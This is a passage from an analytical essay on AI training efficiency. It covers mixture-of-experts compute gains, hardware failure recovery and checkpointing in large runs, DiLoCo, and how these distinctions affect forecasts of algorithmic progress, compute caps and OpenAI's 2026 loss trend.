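Rounding errors in the gate's scores can change which expert a token goes to. When Fedus and colleagues trained a model with 32 experts entirely in bfloat16, it diverged. Using 32-bit numbers only inside the gate made training stable. It was as fast as training entirely in bfloat16, and 20 per cent faster than using 32-bit numbers throughout. Lepikhin and colleagues had used 32-bit numbers for their main models. They also tried a trillion-parameter model with 16-bit activations, but left out its results because of numerical problems.

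Later models show no simple link between mixture-of-experts architecture and training instability. In the K2-Horizon family, one of the two mixture-of-experts models had the lowest rate of loss spikes and the other had the highest.

### Recent open models

DeepSeek-V3 has 256 selectable experts in most layers and uses eight of them per token, plus one shared expert. Kimi K2 also uses eight plus a shared one, but chooses from 384. The table shows how many 80-gigabyte H100s are needed just to hold the training state of each of several open models, at 16 bytes per parameter.

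| Model | Total parameters | Used per token | H100s for the training state | H100s for a dense model with equal FLOPs per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 (2024) | 671 billion | 37 billion | 135 | 8 |
| Kimi K2 (2025) | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | 200 | 7 |
| Nemotron 3 Super (2026) | 120 billion | 12 billion | 24 | 3 |
| K2-Horizon flagship (2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 75 | 5 |

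### Estimates from 2-fold to 20-fold

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach and colleagues use an estimate from the literature that mixture-of-experts models give a compute-equivalent gain of a factor of 2, the lowest of the common estimates. They treat it as an upper bound, apply it at every compute budget, and leave a proper scaling study to future work.

Tian and colleagues trained over 300 models and found that the gain grows with the compute budget and with the share of experts not used for each token. For a model that uses about 3 per cent of its experts per token, their fitted formula gives a gain of 4.6 at 10^20 FLOPs and 7.2 at 10^22. To check the prediction, they trained Ling-mini-beta and a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The dense model used 7.2 times as much compute as Ling-mini-beta, and their final losses differed by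 about 0.01. On the illustrative scaling curve used earlier, that difference corresponds to roughly a fifth of the dense model's compute, so the test supports a gain of about 6 to 9.

*Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts* (Krajewski, Ludziejewski et al., 2024) estimates a 20-fold gain in compute efficiency at 10^20 FLOPs and a more than 40-fold gain beyond 10^25. The paper's published coefficients, which are rounded, roughly reproduce the first estimate, giving 19-fold at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs, but they give only about 28-fold at 5 × 10^25. The paper's largest mixture-of-experts run took less than 10^20 FLOPs, so the second estimate is an extrapolation over more than five orders of magnitude.

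Tian and colleagues attribute the gap between the two studies partly to model design. In the earlier study, Krajewski and colleagues used one sixty-fourth of the expert parameters per token, while Tian and colleagues' basic design used one thirty-second of the selectable experts. Tian and colleagues also tuned the learning rate and batch size for each budget, whereas Krajewski and colleagues kept them fixed.

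Li, Lo and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture-of-Experts Can Surpass Dense LLMs Under Strictly Equal Resource*, set a harder test by giving the mixture-of-experts and dense models the same total number of parameters. With 2 billion parameters and 9.1 × 10^20 FLOPs, the best mixture-of-experts model used about 20 per cent of its parameters per token. It predicted text better than the dense model, but slightly worse than a dense model trained with 1.8 times the compute. Interpolating between the two dense models gives a compute-efficiency gain of about 1.4 times.

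The next table compares the resources each kind of model needs for roughly equal performance. The second row uses Krajewski and colleagues' fitted curves, and the third interpolates Li and colleagues' results.

| Comparison | Saving in FLOPs | Total parameters, relative to dense | Training tokens, relative to dense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-mini-beta and the 6.1-billion dense model | 7.2-fold | 2.9 times | equal |
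| Fitted curves at 1.9 × 10^20 FLOPs | 19-fold | 12 times | 0.2 times |
| Models with 2 billion total parameters | 1.4-fold | equal | 3.3 times |

Much of the disagreement is therefore about which resources a mixture-of-experts model may use more of than a dense model. The saving in FLOPs is largest when extra memory isn't counted, and small when the total number of parameters is fixed. Gundlach and colleagues' factor of 2 combines both kinds of comparison, because one of its sources is Li and colleagues' comparison of equal-size models.

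In 2022, Aidan Clark and colleagues trained every model on 130 billion tokens and concluded that experts stop helping above a certain model size. Krajewski and colleagues attribute this finding to the fixed amount of text, which leaves large models undertrained and hurts mixture-of-experts models more.

Li and colleagues also equalised the text by repeating it. The 7-billion-parameter mixture-of-experts model still predicted text better than its dense counterpart, but it scored only 24.6 per cent on MMLU, a test of knowledge, which is about the level of guessing. It had scored 32.9 per cent when trained without repeated text.

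Models with the same loss may also differ in ability. *Mixture of Parrots* (2024) found that mixture-of-experts models match dense models of the same total size on tasks that depend on memory but do worse on reasoning. Ling-mini-beta fits this pattern only partly. It scored lower than the dense model on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks (35.7 against 48.0), but higher on the mathematics test MATH (29.8 against 23.7).

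### When memory is limited

*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) calculated the best number of experts when the finished model has to fit into a given amount of memory. Each token in the paper's models uses one expert, so a model with one expert is dense.

| Training compute (FLOPs) | 24 GB | 80 GB | 640 GB |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^21 | 16 | 32 or more | 32 or more |
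| 10^22 | 4 | 16 | 32 or more |
| 10^23 | 1 | 8 | 32 or more |
| 10^24 | 1 | 1 | 16 |

Mixture-of-experts models store many parameters but use few of them per token, which helps when compute is scarce. When compute is plentiful but memory is limited, a dense model does better because it uses all its parameters for every prediction. The advantage of mixture-of-experts models therefore grows with the compute budget only if memory can grow too.

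### Efficiency or usable compute?

Dense and mixture-of-experts models both train well at the budgets in these experiments, but mixture-of-experts models need fewer FLOPs to reach the same loss. Their main benefit is therefore a gain in compute efficiency, which probably grows with scale. Smaller runs also benefit. At 10^19 FLOPs, the largest budget in Patel and Han's experiment, Tian and colleagues' formula gives a 3.6-fold gain. Patel and Han measured a similar gain, 3.7-fold, for six years of model recipes, and the changes they list do not include experts.

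DeepSeek-V3 was trained with about 3.3 × 10^24 FLOPs, a twelfth of the compute used for the dense Llama 3 405B, and did better on most benchmarks in DeepSeek's own tests. The mixture-of-experts design does not account for the whole difference, because the models also differ in data and training methods. Llama 3 405B shows that developers could use the larger amount of compute to train a dense model.

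It is less clear whether experts also raise usable compute. They need more memory and communication, and they use up the supply of text sooner. At 10^22 FLOPs, Ludziejewski and colleagues calculate that the best model with 32 experts needs 137 billion tokens, while the best dense model needs 89 billion. Since the compute of a balanced run grows roughly with the square of its tokens, the same text would support only about 40 per cent as much compute with the 32-expert model as with the dense one. But Tian and colleagues found that mixture-of-experts models work best with larger batches, which more chips can share. Experts also provide another way to divide a model across chips. Nobody has measured whether these advantages outweigh the disadvantages.

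The engineering that made these models trainable more clearly increased usable compute. Balancing the load across experts keeps the chips busy, and computing the gate at higher numerical precision prevents runs from diverging. Without these techniques, a large mixture-of-experts run might waste most of its chips' time or fail, but neither is meant to lower the loss per FLOP in a run that already works.

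Patel and Han do not explain why they put experts in the usable-compute group. They may be thinking of this engineering, or of the number of parameters a developer can train with a given amount of compute. Training a dense model with Kimi K2's trillion parameters on the same text would take about 9 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 30 times as many as Kimi K2 took. Experts made it practical to train a trillion parameters by reducing the FLOPs per token, which is a gain in efficiency even though the resulting model is much larger.

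## Hardware failures in runs that last months

While Meta trained Llama 3 405B on 16,384 H100s, 419 unexpected interruptions stopped the run in 54 days. From this record, Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won’t limit AI scaling* estimates that one H100 fails about once every 50,000 hours, or almost six years. A single chip would therefore have a 97 per cent chance of getting through the 54 days. But in a synchronous run the chips exchange results at every step, so all of them stop when one fails. The average time between failures is

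M = 50,000 hours / number of chips.

This formula gives three hours between failures for 16,384 chips, 30 minutes for 100,000 and three minutes for a million. *LLM360 K2* (2025) reports hardware problems almost every week on 480 GPUs, where the formula gives one every four days. The estimate is rough because it counts software bugs and broken cables as chip failures.

### How often to save

Training software regularly saves a checkpoint of the parameters, the optimiser's running averages and the position in the training text. After a failure, the operators replace the faulty machine, load the last checkpoint and repeat the steps since then. Without checkpoints, they would have to start again from the beginning after every failure. If failures occur every M hours on average, completing T hours of training this way would take M(e^(T/M) − 1) hours on average. With a failure every three hours,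 one day of training would take about a year.

Suppose training pauses for a time c at each save, the interval between saves is t, and each restart takes r. A failure comes on average halfway through an interval and destroys t/2 of work. The share of time lost is

L(t) = c/t + t/(2M) + r/M.

The derivative, −c/t² + 1/(2M), is zero at

t = √(2cM).

The first two terms are then equal and add up to √(2c/M). Epoch AI estimates that each save of Llama 3 405B took 2.5 seconds, which makes the best interval about four minutes. The table uses the same saving time and an assumed restart time of ten minutes.

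| Chips | Time between failures | Best interval | Lost to saving and repeated steps | Lost to restarts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 3 hours | 3.9 minutes | 2.1% | 5.5% |
| 100,000 | 30 minutes | 1.6 minutes | 5.3% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 3 minutes | 0.5 minutes | 17% | Almost everything |

Epoch AI concludes that failures would not stop training until a cluster had about 70 million GPUs, or 560 million if the chips keep copies of one another's state in memory. But its formula leaves out the time it takes to restart after a failure. If each restart took ten minutes, a synchronous run on 150,000 chips would lose half its time to restarts, so recovering quickly matters more than saving checkpoints quickly.

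The rule for t, known as the Young/Daly formula, also assumes that training pauses during each save. Recent systems save every step or every few steps, according to the blog post *The Checkpoint Tax at 16k GPUs*. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that saves at every step and slows training by less than 0.9 per cent. The system keeps backups on other servers in the cluster, so a restart need not wait for remote storage.

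### Interruptions in large runs

*OPT* records at least 35 manual restarts and an estimated 70 or more automatic ones in two months on 992 A100s. That is about one restart per 14,000 GPU-hours, almost four times the rate of Llama 3. *Efficient Training of Large Language Models on Distributed Infrastructures* puts the lost time at 56 per cent, based on a comparison with an ideal training time. The computation would have taken 25 days at the best speed Meta reported, so the lost time probably includes periods when training ran slowly as well as periods when it stopped.

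Later teams automated most of the recovery. *MegaScale* reports that ByteDance's software restored one production run more than 100 times over several weeks. During the 54 days of Llama 3 training, Meta's engineers had to intervene significantly only three times.

*Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) describes a newer Meta job that ran on about 32,000 GPUs and was productive 95 to 97 per cent of the time. It had 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers. With eight GPUs per server, that is one interruption per 83,000 GPU-hours, compared with one per 51,000 for Llama 3.

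| Cause | Llama 3 405B | Newer Meta job |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty GPU, excluding memory | 35.3% | 7.4% |
| GPU main memory | 17.2% | 22.9% |
| PCIe devices (components on a server's internal connections) | not listed | 18.0% |
| Software bugs | 12.9% | 7.1% |
| Network switches and cables | 8.4% | 5.3% |
| Silent data corruption | 1.4% | 5.5%, with other numerical errors |

The Llama 3 shares here are calculated from the published counts. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* gives 30.1 per cent for faulty GPUs, but 148 of 419 interruptions is 35.3 per cent. Meta later fixed specific GPU faults and removed misbehaving GPUs more aggressively, which left memory as the largest cause of interruptions.

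People also stop runs on purpose to change code or data. Such changes accounted for 17 per cent of the incidents that Wan and colleagues counted across ByteDance's training jobs in three months, so ByteDance holds some code changes back until a failure stops the run anyway.

### Restarting only part of a cluster

Google raised the productive share of training time in its largest Gemini 1.0 run from 85 to 97 per cent, according to *Gemini* (2023). It trained Gemini 2.5 on several groups of 8,960 TPUs in different data centres, and hardware failures interrupted training several times an hour. According to *Gemini 2.5* (2025), the software now drops the affected group of chips and continues at about 97 per cent of full speed. Each interruption delays training by tens of seconds, whereas waiting for replacement machines used to take ten minutes or more.

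The chips spent 93.4 per cent of the Gemini 2.5 run computing. About 4.5 per cent of the steps they computed were replays or rollbacks, so only about 89 per cent of the run's time went to new training steps.

Google's hardware also makes it easier to work around a failure. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) describes a machine with 9,216 TPUs and 2,304 host computers. If each host worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would be working at once only 10 per cent of the time. Optical switches let the operators replace any block of 64 chips with a spare block elsewhere in the machine.

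Salpekar and colleagues tested partial restarts on 98,000 H100s in four buildings. They divided the GPUs into 12 groups, each with a complete copy of the model. When a GPU fails, only its group restarts. To rejoin, the group copies the current parameters from a healthy group and contributes a zero gradient for that step. It then receives the same combined gradient as the others and makes the same update, so all the copies are identical again.

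The paper assumes a failure every 18 minutes. With ten-minute restarts of the whole cluster, training would be productive for 8 of those 18 minutes, or 44 per cent. With partial restarts, all the groups stop for three minutes and 11 of the 12 train for the other seven, which gives

(8 + 7 × 11/12) / 18 = 80 per cent.

These figures are calculated from one short test, in which training stopped for about three minutes after the failure and for another 100 seconds when the group rejoined. Stoppages of that length would give 71 per cent. The higher figure depends on two fixes that Meta had not yet tested at full scale.

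The assumed failure rate matters even more. It matches a 2025 projection by Meta researchers of a failure every 14 minutes on 131,072 GPUs, quoted in Futuriom's *Clockwork.io Guarantees AI Training Uptime* (2026). Extrapolating from the 32,000-GPU job instead gives a failure every 50 minutes on 100,000 GPUs, and the productive share would then be 80 per cent with full restarts and 93 per cent with partial ones.

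### Silent corruption and slow machines

Some faulty chips keep running and return wrong numbers without an error message. Engineers call this silent data corruption. In bfloat16, flipping the last fraction bit of 0.5 gives 0.504, which is harmless, but flipping the first exponent bit gives 1.7 × 10^38. When the chips average their gradients, the error reaches every copy of the model.

Altenbernd and Wiesner (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, studied silent data corruption in models with up to 1.3 billion parameters. The corruption could cause short loss spikes or lasting changes to the parameters. Recomputing the latest training step limited the damage.

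These faults are hard to find. *SDCs in the Wild* (Zheng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which ByteDance's engineers started ten runs from the same checkpoint. The loss spiked at different steps in some runs and not at all in others, and the cause was a defective GPU. Defective GPUs may also have caused some unexplained loss spikes in other large runs. Standard stress tests miss over 60 per cent of ByteDance's defective GPUs, because many faults appear only with particular data. About 40 per cent of the faults first appeared around a year after installation, so testing new chips is not enough.

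Zheng and colleagues find faulty GPUs by replaying the exact training step. They give two copies of the model the same batch and fix every source of randomness, so healthy chips produce identical bits. The first difference points to the faulty group, and a layer-by-layer comparison then identifies the GPU.

Using a detector that slows training by 0.86 per cent, Lei, Zheng and colleagues found 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours (*Safeguarding LLM Training at Scale*). At that rate, a cluster of 100,000 GPUs would have an incident about every 19 hours. Google replayed 0.25 per cent of the steps in the Gemini 2.5 run because it suspected corruption, and 6 per cent of those replays confirmed it.

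If one of 16,384 chips runs at 80 per cent of its normal speed and the others have to wait for it, the run loses as much computation as if about 3,300 chips had failed. Slowdowns from network congestion last 72 minutes on average, according to measurements cited in *MCCL* (2026). To find the slow chip, Salpekar and colleagues look for the one that spends the least time in exchanges with the others, because it arrives last, when the rest have already been waiting.

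### Training across sites with DiLoCo

Data centres far apart have slower links between them, and exchanging gradients at every step can take too long. DiLoCo, a method from Google DeepMind, makes the exchanges less frequent:

1. K groups of chips start with the same parameters θ.
2. Each group trains on different text for H steps, usually with AdamW, and reaches its own parameters θ_k.
3. The groups average their changes: Δ = (1/K) × Σ(θ − θ_k).
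4. A second optimiser treats Δ as a gradient and updates θ, and every group continues from the result.

This divides the total traffic by H. Sending Llama 3 405B's 810 gigabytes of parameters once per six-second step would require 135 gigabytes per second, but sending them once every 24 steps requires an average of 5.6 gigabytes per second. A later version sends a different part of the model at each step to avoid bursts of traffic.

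In both versions, a failed group still delays the others. Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) removed this dependence in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. A central program combines only the updates that arrive in time and gives more weight to groups that have processed more text.

A simulation covered 1.2 million chips that each failed once a year on average, which meant one failure every 26 seconds. Ordinary data parallelism was productive for 27 per cent of the time, data parallelism with Google's partial restarts for 58 per cent, and the new method with eight groups for 88 per cent. Each simulated chip failed almost six times as often as Llama 3's record suggests.

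The new method appears to reduce quality only slightly, if at all. Without failures, a 5-billion-parameter model trained on a trillion tokens averaged 69.8 per cent on text benchmarks with the new method and 70.1 with data parallelism. With failures, it averaged 69.8 with the new method and 69.7 with data parallelism. But a small difference in loss may not show up in benchmark averages. On the illustrative scaling curve, a loss 0.01 higher would correspond to about 16 per cent of this run's compute.

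Coordinating chips too loosely can also make the model worse. In a test with chips of different speeds, the central program combined updates as soon as one group was ready, and the average vision score fell from 37.6 to 25.7. Waiting briefly for other groups raised it to 37.0 without leaving any chips idle.

The 5-billion-parameter run took about 3 × 10^22 FLOPs. In 2024, the company Prime Intellect used a version of DiLoCo to train INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model, on computers on three continents. That run took about twice as much compute. Each run used less than a five-hundredth of the compute of Llama 3 405B, so they are limited evidence for the largest models. Gemini 2.5 also trained across several data centres, but its chips synchronised at every step.

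### Can failure recovery improve compute efficiency?

Loading a checkpoint does not change what the model learns from each step. The final run reaches the same loss with the same FLOPs, so the compute-equivalent gain is exactly 1, or slightly less if repeated steps are counted. DiLoCo changes the updates, but so far it has at best matched ordinary training. In one experiment, Douillard and colleagues temporarily used four times as many chips while keeping the total FLOPs and training text fixed. Training took 62 per cent of its original time with DiLoCo and 80 per cent with data parallelism, and the benchmark scores barely changed.

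Failure recovery is therefore the clearest case of a gain in usable compute. Without checkpoints, N chips with a deadline of D hours could complete an average of

50,000 × ln(1 + N × D/50,000)

chip-hours of uninterrupted training. For 16,384 H100s and 73 days, this is about 318,000 chip-hours, or 19 hours of training on the whole cluster. At Meta's utilisation, that would amount to 4.6 × 10^23 FLOPs, one and a half times GPT-3's training compute. Llama 3 405B took about 80 times as much. Because of the logarithm, eight times as many chips would raise the limit by only a third.

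Checkpointing is an old and simple technique, and nobody would attempt such a run without it, so newer methods should be judged only by what they add to it. By Meta's figures for 100,000 GPUs, partial restarts increase the useful computation in a given time by 80 per cent if failures come every 18 minutes, but by only 16 per cent if they come every 50 minutes. The benefit grows with the size of the cluster. In Google's simulation of 1.2 million chips, the productive share more than tripled.

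## What the distinction changes in forecasts of AI progress

Forecasters usually multiply the growth of training compute by the growth of compute efficiency to get the growth of effective compute. If training compute grows fivefold in a year and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. Because the two factors multiply, each one's share of the growth is its logarithm divided by the logarithm of the total. Training compute's share is ln 5/ln 15, or 59 per cent. If efficiency grows tenfold a year, Epoch AI's best guess, training compute's share drops to 41 per cent. *My picture of the present in AI* attributes perhaps 60 or 80 per cent of AI progress to better algorithms, and the rest to larger training runs and higher spending on data.

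Such a forecast counts work that raises usable compute as compute growth. Suppose a developer buys five times as many chips, and utilisation would halve without new software for splitting the model. Training compute grows fivefold with the software, but would have grown only 2.5-fold without it. The forecaster credits the whole fivefold increase to compute. The total is correct, but the forecast doesn't show that half of the FLOPs depended on research.

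Scale-dependent gains cause the opposite error, because a comparison with LSTMs shows an efficiency gain even in a year when developers only bought more chips. Neither error matters much while compute and research grow at their usual rates, but if one of them slows down, the other factor in the forecast will slow down too.

### Byrnes on double counting

In February 2026, Steven Byrnes questioned the high estimates of yearly efficiency gains for similar reasons. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* sorts algorithmic progress into five categories. The table gives his estimates and the part of a growth forecast that each category would change.

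| Category | Byrnes's estimate | Part of the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Core learning algorithm | Probably under 10-fold since 2018, apart from the well-tuned transformer | Efficiency |
| Methods for long passages | Very important, no figure | Mostly compute |
| Optimisation for particular chips and models | About 3- to 20-fold on a fixed setup, with a ceiling | Compute |
| Better data, including distillation | Important, no figure for training | Efficiency |
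| Reasoning, human feedback, images, tools | Not measurable as efficiency | Neither |

Optimisation includes faster attention, shorter number formats and better ways of splitting a model across chips. Byrnes thinks a 20-fold gain is possible if the first version of the software was careless, and perhaps a threefold gain many months later. Such gains cannot continue indefinitely on the same chips because utilisation cannot exceed 100 per cent. Developers must still keep optimising, since every larger cluster and faster chip brings new bottlenecks.

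In Byrnes's example, a company trains at 60 per cent utilisation and then buys more chips. The extra communication reduces utilisation to 40 per cent, and the company's engineers then restore it to 60. The company might record this as a 1.5-fold algorithmic gain. Byrnes would count it as compute growth, because an outsider sees more chips at the same utilisation.

If the company doubled its chips, training compute grew by a factor of 2 × (40/60) × 1.5 = 2. A forecaster who multiplies this by a separate algorithmic gain of 1.5 gets 3, which is 50% too high. Repeating the mistake every year for seven years would inflate the forecast 17-fold.

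Byrnes suspects that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this mistake when he guessed in 2025 that algorithmic progress was about fourfold a year. That would be a 16,000-fold gain over seven years. Byrnes cannot find even 3,000-fold in his five categories without counting some optimisation twice. Some commenters replied that Amodei may have meant only the current rate, with slower progress in earlier years. Byrnes accepts this to a small extent but thinks Amodei's statement still implies at least 3,000-fold. In response to other comments, he raised his estimate of the gains in the core algorithm since the transformer and the Chinchilla correction to 10-fold, from 3- to 5-fold.

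The charge of double counting is plausible but unproven. Amodei defined his "compute multipliers" by price, such as reaching the same score on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, and said new hardware has the same effect. He started from a rate of 1.68-fold a year, equivalent to Hernandez and Brown's doubling every 16 months, and noted that this rate left out gains from hardware and from running models more efficiently. If his fourfold figure includes both, it is a legitimate estimate of falling cost, and double counting occurs only when someone multiplies it by the growth in FLOPs or in computing power per dollar. Byrnes, who has no experience of training language models, says he is confused about what Amodei meant.

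Byrnes also checked his categories against nanochat, a small open project by Andrej Karpathy. Karpathy matched GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, whereas OpenAI's original run cost about $43,000. Byrnes suggests that this 600-fold saving could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 5 from better learning algorithms, 2.5 from optimisation and 8 from better data. Only the algorithms and the data reduce the number of FLOPs, by a factor of 40 over seven years, or 1.7 per year. That is close to Patel and Han's 1.57, but Byrnes chose his factors to fit the total and did not measure them.

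### Would frozen compute slow algorithmic progress?

Scale-dependent gains suggest that efficiency would improve more slowly if compute stopped growing. The argument has four premises:

1. Most past efficiency gains depended on scale.
2. With fixed budgets, developers would have received only a small part of those gains.
3. Future gains will depend on scale in the same way.
4. Researchers need growing amounts of compute to find and test new methods.

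The evidence that most past gains depended on scale comes mainly from Gundlach and colleagues, who measured pretraining loss in small models. They did not test better data or later stages of training, and data may be the larger source of progress. Forethought suspects that gains from reinforcement learning depend on scale too. A model has to solve a task at least occasionally before training can reinforce its successes, and small models stop improving at a much lower level of performance. Epoch AI thinks that training GPT-2 to reason would have been a waste of time. But nobody has measured the compute-equivalent gain of reinforcement learning at several scales.

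How much a fixed compute budget would have slowed past progress depends on the size of the budget. Forethought's estimate that efficiency would have doubled every 13 months instead of every 7 applies only to runs of 10^18 FLOPs.

Patel and Han's claim strengthens this premise. A method that raises the ceiling on usable compute from 10^25 to 10^27 FLOPs does not help a developer who is allowed only 10^24. If model research mainly produced such methods, a freeze would remove most of the research's value. Better utilisation would still help on a fixed number of chips, but a chip reaches at most about 80 per cent on large matrix multiplications, so a developer starting at 40 per cent could only double its useful FLOPs.

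The weakest part of the argument is the assumption that the future will resemble the past. Forethought describes a world in which each level of compute makes a new pool of methods worth finding. A method that cuts compute needs by a factor of 3 today might cut them by a factor of 100 in much larger runs. We could then infer little about the size of one pool from the size of the previous one, and freezing compute at 10^32 FLOPs could leave researchers with many more discoveries to make than freezing it at 10^27. Epoch AI adds that researchers might find methods with far steeper scaling curves, or many methods that bring big gains at any scale. It thinks both are probably hard, since otherwise people would have found them already, but a very large number of automated researchers might succeed.

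Barnett (2025) catalogued 36 innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 and estimated how much compute was needed to develop them. Half would have been possible with only eight H100s, or with no more FLOPs than GPT-2's training. This is good evidence that a freeze would not stop researchers from innovating. However, the count does not weight innovations by their value, so the other half could include the most valuable ones.

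Confirming that a method works can also take much more compute than inventing it. Epoch AI quotes Alex Paino, who worked on the pretraining of GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale." Developers who could not run large tests would have trouble telling these ideas from the ones that keep working at large scale.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, model this dependence formally. They study METR's time horizon, the length of the tasks that AI agents can complete, measured by how long the tasks take people. The time horizon and compute both grew at constant exponential rates from 2019 to 2025. In the model, spending on compute also produces algorithmic progress, so the growth rate of the time horizon is proportional to that of compute. If the growth rate of compute halved, a time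 horizon that had doubled every seven months would double every fourteen. The model assumes that software cannot improve itself ever faster on fixed hardware, so its results are not evidence for that claim.

### A software intelligence explosion

Some researchers expect that once AI systems do AI research, better software will make those systems better at research, so they will improve the software faster still, even without new chips. The strength of this loop depends on r, the returns to research. When the total research effort so far doubles, compute efficiency rises by a factor of 2^r. If r is greater than 1, each doubling of efficiency comes sooner than the last.

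Published estimates of r lie on both sides of 1. Epoch AI points out two opposing errors in them. Many assume that efficiency grows threefold a year. If it grows tenfold with the same research effort, r rises by a factor of ln 10/ln 3, or about 2.1. But the estimates also count gains from larger training runs as gains from research. If efficiency at fixed compute doubles every 13 months instead of every 7, r falls to 7/13 (about 0.54) of its original value. Together the corrections would multiply r by about 1.1. Both inputs are very uncertain, so the calculation mainly shows that an estimate of r can change a lot in either direction. Epoch AI now considers a software intelligence explosion less likely than before, and gives a probability of about 15 per cent to an extreme version with five orders of magnitude of software progress in one year.

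The largest training run can grow even if the number of chips stays the same. With 16-bit numbers and 40 per cent utilisation, about 33,000 H100s can perform 10^26 FLOPs in three months. That is only 2 per cent of the capacity of Colossus 2, the largest data centre. Automated researchers could therefore make much larger runs possible by improving the software that spreads training over a whole site. However, the researchers also need compute to operate, so they would compete with those runs for the same chips.

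### Caps on training runs

Several proposals for slowing AI development would limit the FLOPs in a single training run. Forethought discusses a draft international agreement with a limit of 10^24. The draft assumes that the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of three every year, and therefore also calls for restrictions on research. The table shows how long it would take for a run of 10^24 FLOPs to match one that takes 10^26 today, if efficiency grew at a constant rate.

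| Yearly efficiency gain | Basis | Years until a 100-fold gain |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | Epoch AI's best guess for all training | 2.0 |
| 3 | Ho and colleagues | 4.2 |
| 1.9 | Forethought, runs fixed at 10^18 FLOPs | 7.2 |
| 1.57 | Patel and Han, small runs | 10.2 |

If past gains depended mostly on scale, the slower rates are more relevant under a cap, and the case for restricting research becomes weaker. This is consistent with Barnett's finding that a cap would have allowed many of the same inventions. Vaswani and colleagues trained the first transformers on one machine with eight chips, so a strict cap would have prevented the runs in which transformers had their greatest advantage, but not their invention.

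Forethought is more pessimistic about plans that let compute grow while holding back algorithms. *AI 2040*, for example, proposes increasing training runs from 10^26 FLOPs now to 10^32 in 2035. With that much compute, even a badly built version of an important new method would clearly beat the old one, so researchers would probably notice it. By the same reasoning, a compute cap would be less effective if the next important gains came from data or from methods that work equally well at every scale.

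A cap on FLOPs would also remove much of the reason to develop larger synchronous clusters. Methods such as DiLoCo could still matter, because anyone secretly exceeding the cap might spread a training run over several smaller sites.

### OpenAI's loss trend

Developments in 2026 partly test how much efficiency can grow without larger runs. In November, OpenAI published the pretraining loss of its models since GPT-3.5, measured on the same held-out sample of its own code. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to these losses, leaving out OpenAI's internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026, and since then it has fallen at a rate of 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast.

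GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart, have nearly the same loss. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi infers that OpenAI's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. The loss began to fall quickly with GPT-5.3. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5, because OpenAI could improve its models faster by expanding the later stages, which had been a small part of the total.

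Converting these rates into effective compute requires the irreducible loss, which nobody knows. The next table therefore uses three possible values for it, with the illustrative exponent of 0.15 and starting losses of 0.90 for the earlier period and 0.80 for the later one.

| Assumed irreducible loss | Yearly growth in effective compute before 2026 | Yearly growth since February 2026 |
|---|---|---|
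| 0 | 1.2-fold | 4-fold |
| 0.3 | 1.3-fold | 12-fold |
| 0.5 | 1.5-fold | 130-fold |

The exponent for OpenAI's code may well differ, and it would change with the assumed irreducible loss. Even so, growth before 2026 was strikingly slower than the 15-fold growth that fivefold growth in compute and threefold growth in efficiency should have produced. OpenAI's pretraining fell far behind the industry's trend for several years, so part of the later acceleration may have been catching up.

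gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, proposes just that. OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and its president, Greg Brockman, described the model code-named Spud, from about March 2026, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw suggests that OpenAI solved its pretraining problems, applied the accumulated research, and then used chips that had been waiting for a larger run. gw regards this as the explanation to beat and does not claim to know that it is true. If it is right, the acceleration combines a higher ceiling on usable compute with several efficiency gains, and it should slow down once OpenAI has used up the backlog.

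OpenAI's account is compatible with this. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* reports that the company attributes the acceleration mainly to long-term investment in research and compute, and only partly to automation. That explanation does not specify how much research and compute each contributed.

The change may also look larger than it is. The steep part of the curve covers only about nine months, and the held-out text is small. Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, suspects a measurement artefact. OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and it is unclear whether the published values correct for that. The tokenizer change would not explain why the later models' loss began to fall faster in 2026, since those models share a tokenizer.

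Capability scores show no similar break. Epoch AI finds that the best score on its capabilities index has risen by a steady 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. METR tentatively suggests that models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, which could affect capability scores without affecting pretraining loss (Techkoll, *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Loss-based and capability-based estimates of efficiency gains can therefore differ widely for the same models.

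### Anthropic's acceleration

METR dates the rough doubling of Anthropic's pace of improvement to October 2025. According to Zvi, METR thinks AI's contribution to research probably accounts for most of this acceleration. Chan and Huamani reported that METR ruled out growth in training compute as the cause, but compute may still have contributed to progress. If it grew at the same rate before and after October 2025, it would have helped in both periods without explaining why the second was faster.

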